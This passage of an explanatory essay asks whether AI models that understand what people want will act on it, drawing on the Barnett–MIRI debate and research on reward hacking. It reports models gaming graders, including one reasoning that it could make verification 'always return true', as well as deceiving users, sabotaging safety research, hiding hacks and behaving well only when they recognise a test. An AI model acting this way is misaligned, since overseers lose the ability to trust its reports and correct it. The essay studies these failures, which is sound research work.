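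Developers then train the system on data that are always a proxy for what people want. In the expenses office, the officer's decisions mostly reflect what the office wants, but they also include mistakes and a habit of approving the director's claims without scrutiny. An assistant that predicts the officer's decisions, habits included, will fit this data better than one that does what the office wants. The same problem arises with the human simulator, which reports what an officer would conclude about a receipt.

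Wentworth's hope depends on the data being messy. If the assistant already has a simple representation of what people want, using it will earn a good score. The assistant may never find anything that scores better if the officer's habits are too irregular to learn from the data. The data would have to be good enough to pick out what people want, but too messy for the assistant to learn how the officer makes decisions. Wentworth warns that such data may not exist.

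He put the chance of success at this stage at 10% to 20%, assuming the simple representation exists. Multiplying by 70% gives 7% to 14%, which agrees with his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. He was fairly confident that a network would represent human values but doubted that training would make it act on them. These are one person's estimates from 2020. He most expected failure through deception, which needn't be deliberate, because developers who keep whichever systems seem to work will also keep systems that only seem to work.

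### Did language models make the problem easier?

Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers should have become more optimistic after GPT-4. He agrees that they never doubted an AI would understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. His argument is about having a usable function that rates outcomes as good or bad, which requires more than understanding but doesn't require caring. An AI that merely understood our values might lie about them or say nothing, but GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when people ask it whether an outcome is good. It also usually does what a user means rather than what they literally say. So a developer could soon ask such a model about any outcome and use its answers in place of the endless list of conditions.

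He also offers evidence that MIRI had expected this part to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI described the *Fantasia* scene in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. He had written in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy.

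MIRI's side replies that an AI's ability to understand what people want was never in doubt. Soares, whom Barnett also quotes, recalls people saying that an AI could of course work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia and watching some people, and that the hard part was making it care. Yudkowsky makes much the same point in a 2024 note.

MIRI's reply doesn't fully answer Barnett, because a function that people can consult is more than an AI's understanding of what they want. The person outside the burning building couldn't enter "safe and sound", but today they could type it. Barnett's argument doesn't answer MIRI's main worry either, because the AI could act on something else even if the function were excellent. Barnett himself thinks the present arguments matter far more than who said what ten years ago.

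One current disagreement is over how accurately the function must rate outcomes. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better judgement than an average person's. An average person's judgement may be enough to rate ordinary outcomes, but a capable system that searches for highly rated outcomes will tend to find ones that the function rates too highly. Similarly, a finance officer who is right about 99% of ordinary receipts may be wrong about most receipts made by a skilled forger.

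A deeper disagreement is whether training corrects a wrong goal as reliably as it corrects a false belief. A model that believed a menu proves that a dinner took place would mispredict many kinds of text about restaurants, so pretraining would correct the belief. A wrong goal needn't cause such mistakes, because an assistant that cares only about its score can know as much about receipts as one that cares about what the office wants.

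An optimist can answer that developers choose what to reward, so they can penalise bad behaviour as consistently as pretraining penalises bad predictions. This works where developers can recognise the behaviour as bad. But both assistants get the same reward on claims where the score and the office's wishes agree, and if the officer misjudges a claim, the wrong assistant gets rewarded.

Better knowledge also makes wrong goals easier to learn. Imagine a learner that treats a goal as half as likely for every extra bit it takes to specify:

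odds of the intended goal = 2^(bits for the rival goal − bits for the intended goal)

If "do what the office wants" takes 40 bits to specify and "get a high score" takes 38, the odds of the intended goal against the other are 2⁻², or 1 to 4. If pretraining supplies concepts that shorten the goals to 12 and 10 bits, both become far easier to specify, but the odds are still 1 to 4. These numbers are invented, and real training resembles this calculation only loosely. Text written by people might shorten the intended goal more than the alternatives, which would support Barnett's optimism. The useful question is how easy the intended goal is to learn compared with the others that would earn the same reward.

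### What rewards teach

Pretraining text shows how a conscientious clerk would handle a claim and how an embezzler would. Later training makes some of these behaviors more likely, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scored well, whether or not anyone wanted it.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless case. OpenAI built a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of those answers to train new models, and the habit grew. The models could presumably have said that a user asking about something else didn't want goblins, but this knowledge didn't stop the habit, because the training rewarded it.

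MIRI published Rogero's report, so it comes from one side of the debate, but most of the results it collects come from other organisations. They are useful here because a model that hacks its reward scores well without doing what the user wants.

### Telling disobedience from ignorance

A violation alone doesn't show that a model knew what someone wanted. In one of Rogero's early examples, a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, which fooled the human observer. The program controlling the claw had found a movement that scored well, but it presumably didn't know what the observer wanted.

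In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came closer to separating what a model knows from how it behaves by adding requests to a task's prompt. The table shows METR's results, as Rogero reproduces them.

| Request added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
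| This will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour. All the rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 attempts per prompt. If so, the difference between 80% and 95% is only three attempts, which is too few to conclude that mentioning the designer's intentions made the behaviour worse.

These results show that the prompt stated what people wanted, but not that the model counted its exploit as a violation. It might have regarded a clever trick as within the rules, much as models trained by Khursheed and colleagues argued that a homemade blade was only a small weapon.

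The reasoning that models write out as they work provides better evidence. During training, OpenAI's models described some of their own plans as hacks, and one wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." That model apparently distinguished passing the check from solving the problem. Rogero also cites reports of models that cheated even though their reasoning referred to an instruction not to.

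Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an explicit rationale in the chain of thought in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, and interprets this as a sign that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Some of these models may have misunderstood what the user would accept, while others may have found an excuse. It isn't always possible to tell which from the chain of thought, because it may not faithfully record what produced the action.

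Other cases from 2026 are harder to interpret. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software repair test. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The people who built the test wouldn't want that, but programmers look up existing fixes every day. Unless the task ruled it out, Claude could have thought looking up a fix was acceptable.

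An experiment by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research comes closest to testing whether a model that knows what people want will act on it. As Rogero describes it, they fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and what the grading algorithm rewards, then tested it where human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. Since the researchers had supplied information about both sides, ignorance of what people wanted is an unlikely explanation. Training seems to have shifted o3 towards acting on what the grader rewards.

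The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat less. They understand people better, so one might expect them to cheat less if knowing what people want were enough to prevent it. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a test built to tempt models into cheating, found the same general trend, but with Claude models as the exception. *SpecBench*, which uses long programming tasks, found that more capable models cheated less. Cheating also takes skill, so a trend in either direction could reflect changes in what models can do as well as in what they tend to do.

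### When the knowledge does guide behaviour

These failures come mostly from difficult tasks with automatic grading, where an honest attempt may not succeed. In ordinary use, Barnett's observation holds up well. Someone who asks for a summary usually gets one, and someone who asks an assistant to fill a cauldron doesn't need to tell it not to flood the floor. Rogero cites a study that found severe misconduct, such as flagrantly lying about whether a task had succeeded, in nearly 2% of real programming sessions. Milder misconduct was common, but most users did not encounter the severe kind.

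A model can also act on its knowledge of what people want in some situations and not in others. Anthropic found that models that had learned to reward hack became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Training with human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. In conversation, such a model could accurately describe what its users want, yet ignore it when using tools on a scored task.

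Where knowledge does guide behaviour, pointing to it takes much less work than teaching it, as with the officer's one-line comment about the dates on hotel bills. If the assistant understood hotel bills but didn't follow comments, a longer explanation of the bills wouldn't help, and the office would have to change what the assistant acts on. Teaching a model the principles behind its behaviour, as Kutasov and colleagues did with Claude, may be efficient partly because the model already understands most of the concepts.

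Knowledge of intent can affect what a model learns from a reward. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still exploit the tests, but it is now following instructions when it does so, and it learns less of the deception and sabotage that learning to cheat otherwise causes. If the office rewarded its assistant for skipping the receipt check, the assistant might be less likely to learn to defy the staff if they had told it to skip the check. Rogero notes that the technique has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. Still, it counts against the idea that a model's understanding of what people want has no influence on its motives.

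### What a correct rationale proves

The expenses assistant might approve a dinner with the rationale "The office wants proof that the dinner took place, and the claimant attached a receipt." If the office does want proof, the rationale shows that the assistant knows this. But the assistant could still have approved the dinner because approving claims quickly earns more reward.

Asking the assistant about its decision afterwards has a similar limit. If it approved a claim without reading it and then admitted that the staff would object, this would show that it can recognise the violation. But it might not have considered the objection until someone asked, in which case it was careless rather than defiant. The admission is better evidence about the original decision if the assistant had already mentioned the objection in its reasoning.

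To find out what the assistant acts on, the office can change the staff's wishes and the scoring program separately, tell the assistant about each change, and see what the assistant does.

| What changes | Claim | If the assistant acts on the staff's wishes | If it acts on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff begin to accept card statements, but the scoring program still requires receipts | £40 taxi ride with a card statement | Approves | Rejects |
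| The scoring program stops checking for receipts, but the staff still require them | £40 taxi ride with no proof | Rejects | Approves |

Either assistant could describe the staff's wishes perfectly in both cases. The office would have to repeat the test with different sums, claimants and kinds of work, since good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to a long task with tools. Some test cases should also look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it.

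The office should also avoid penalising the assistant when its reasoning reveals a hack, because this can teach a model to hide the hack and keep using it, as Rogero notes.

Looking inside the network could help. *Alignment By Default* suggests searching there for a simple representation of human values, but warns that people might not recognise one if they found it. Even a clear representation of what the staff want would only be evidence that the assistant knows their wishes, because an assistant that works around those wishes has to represent them too. To test whether the assistant acts on them, researchers would need to alter the representation and see how its decisions change. If they changed it from "requires a receipt" to "accepts a card statement", an assistant that acts on the staff's wishes should start to approve claims with card statements, while one that acts on the score might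 change only its written rationales.
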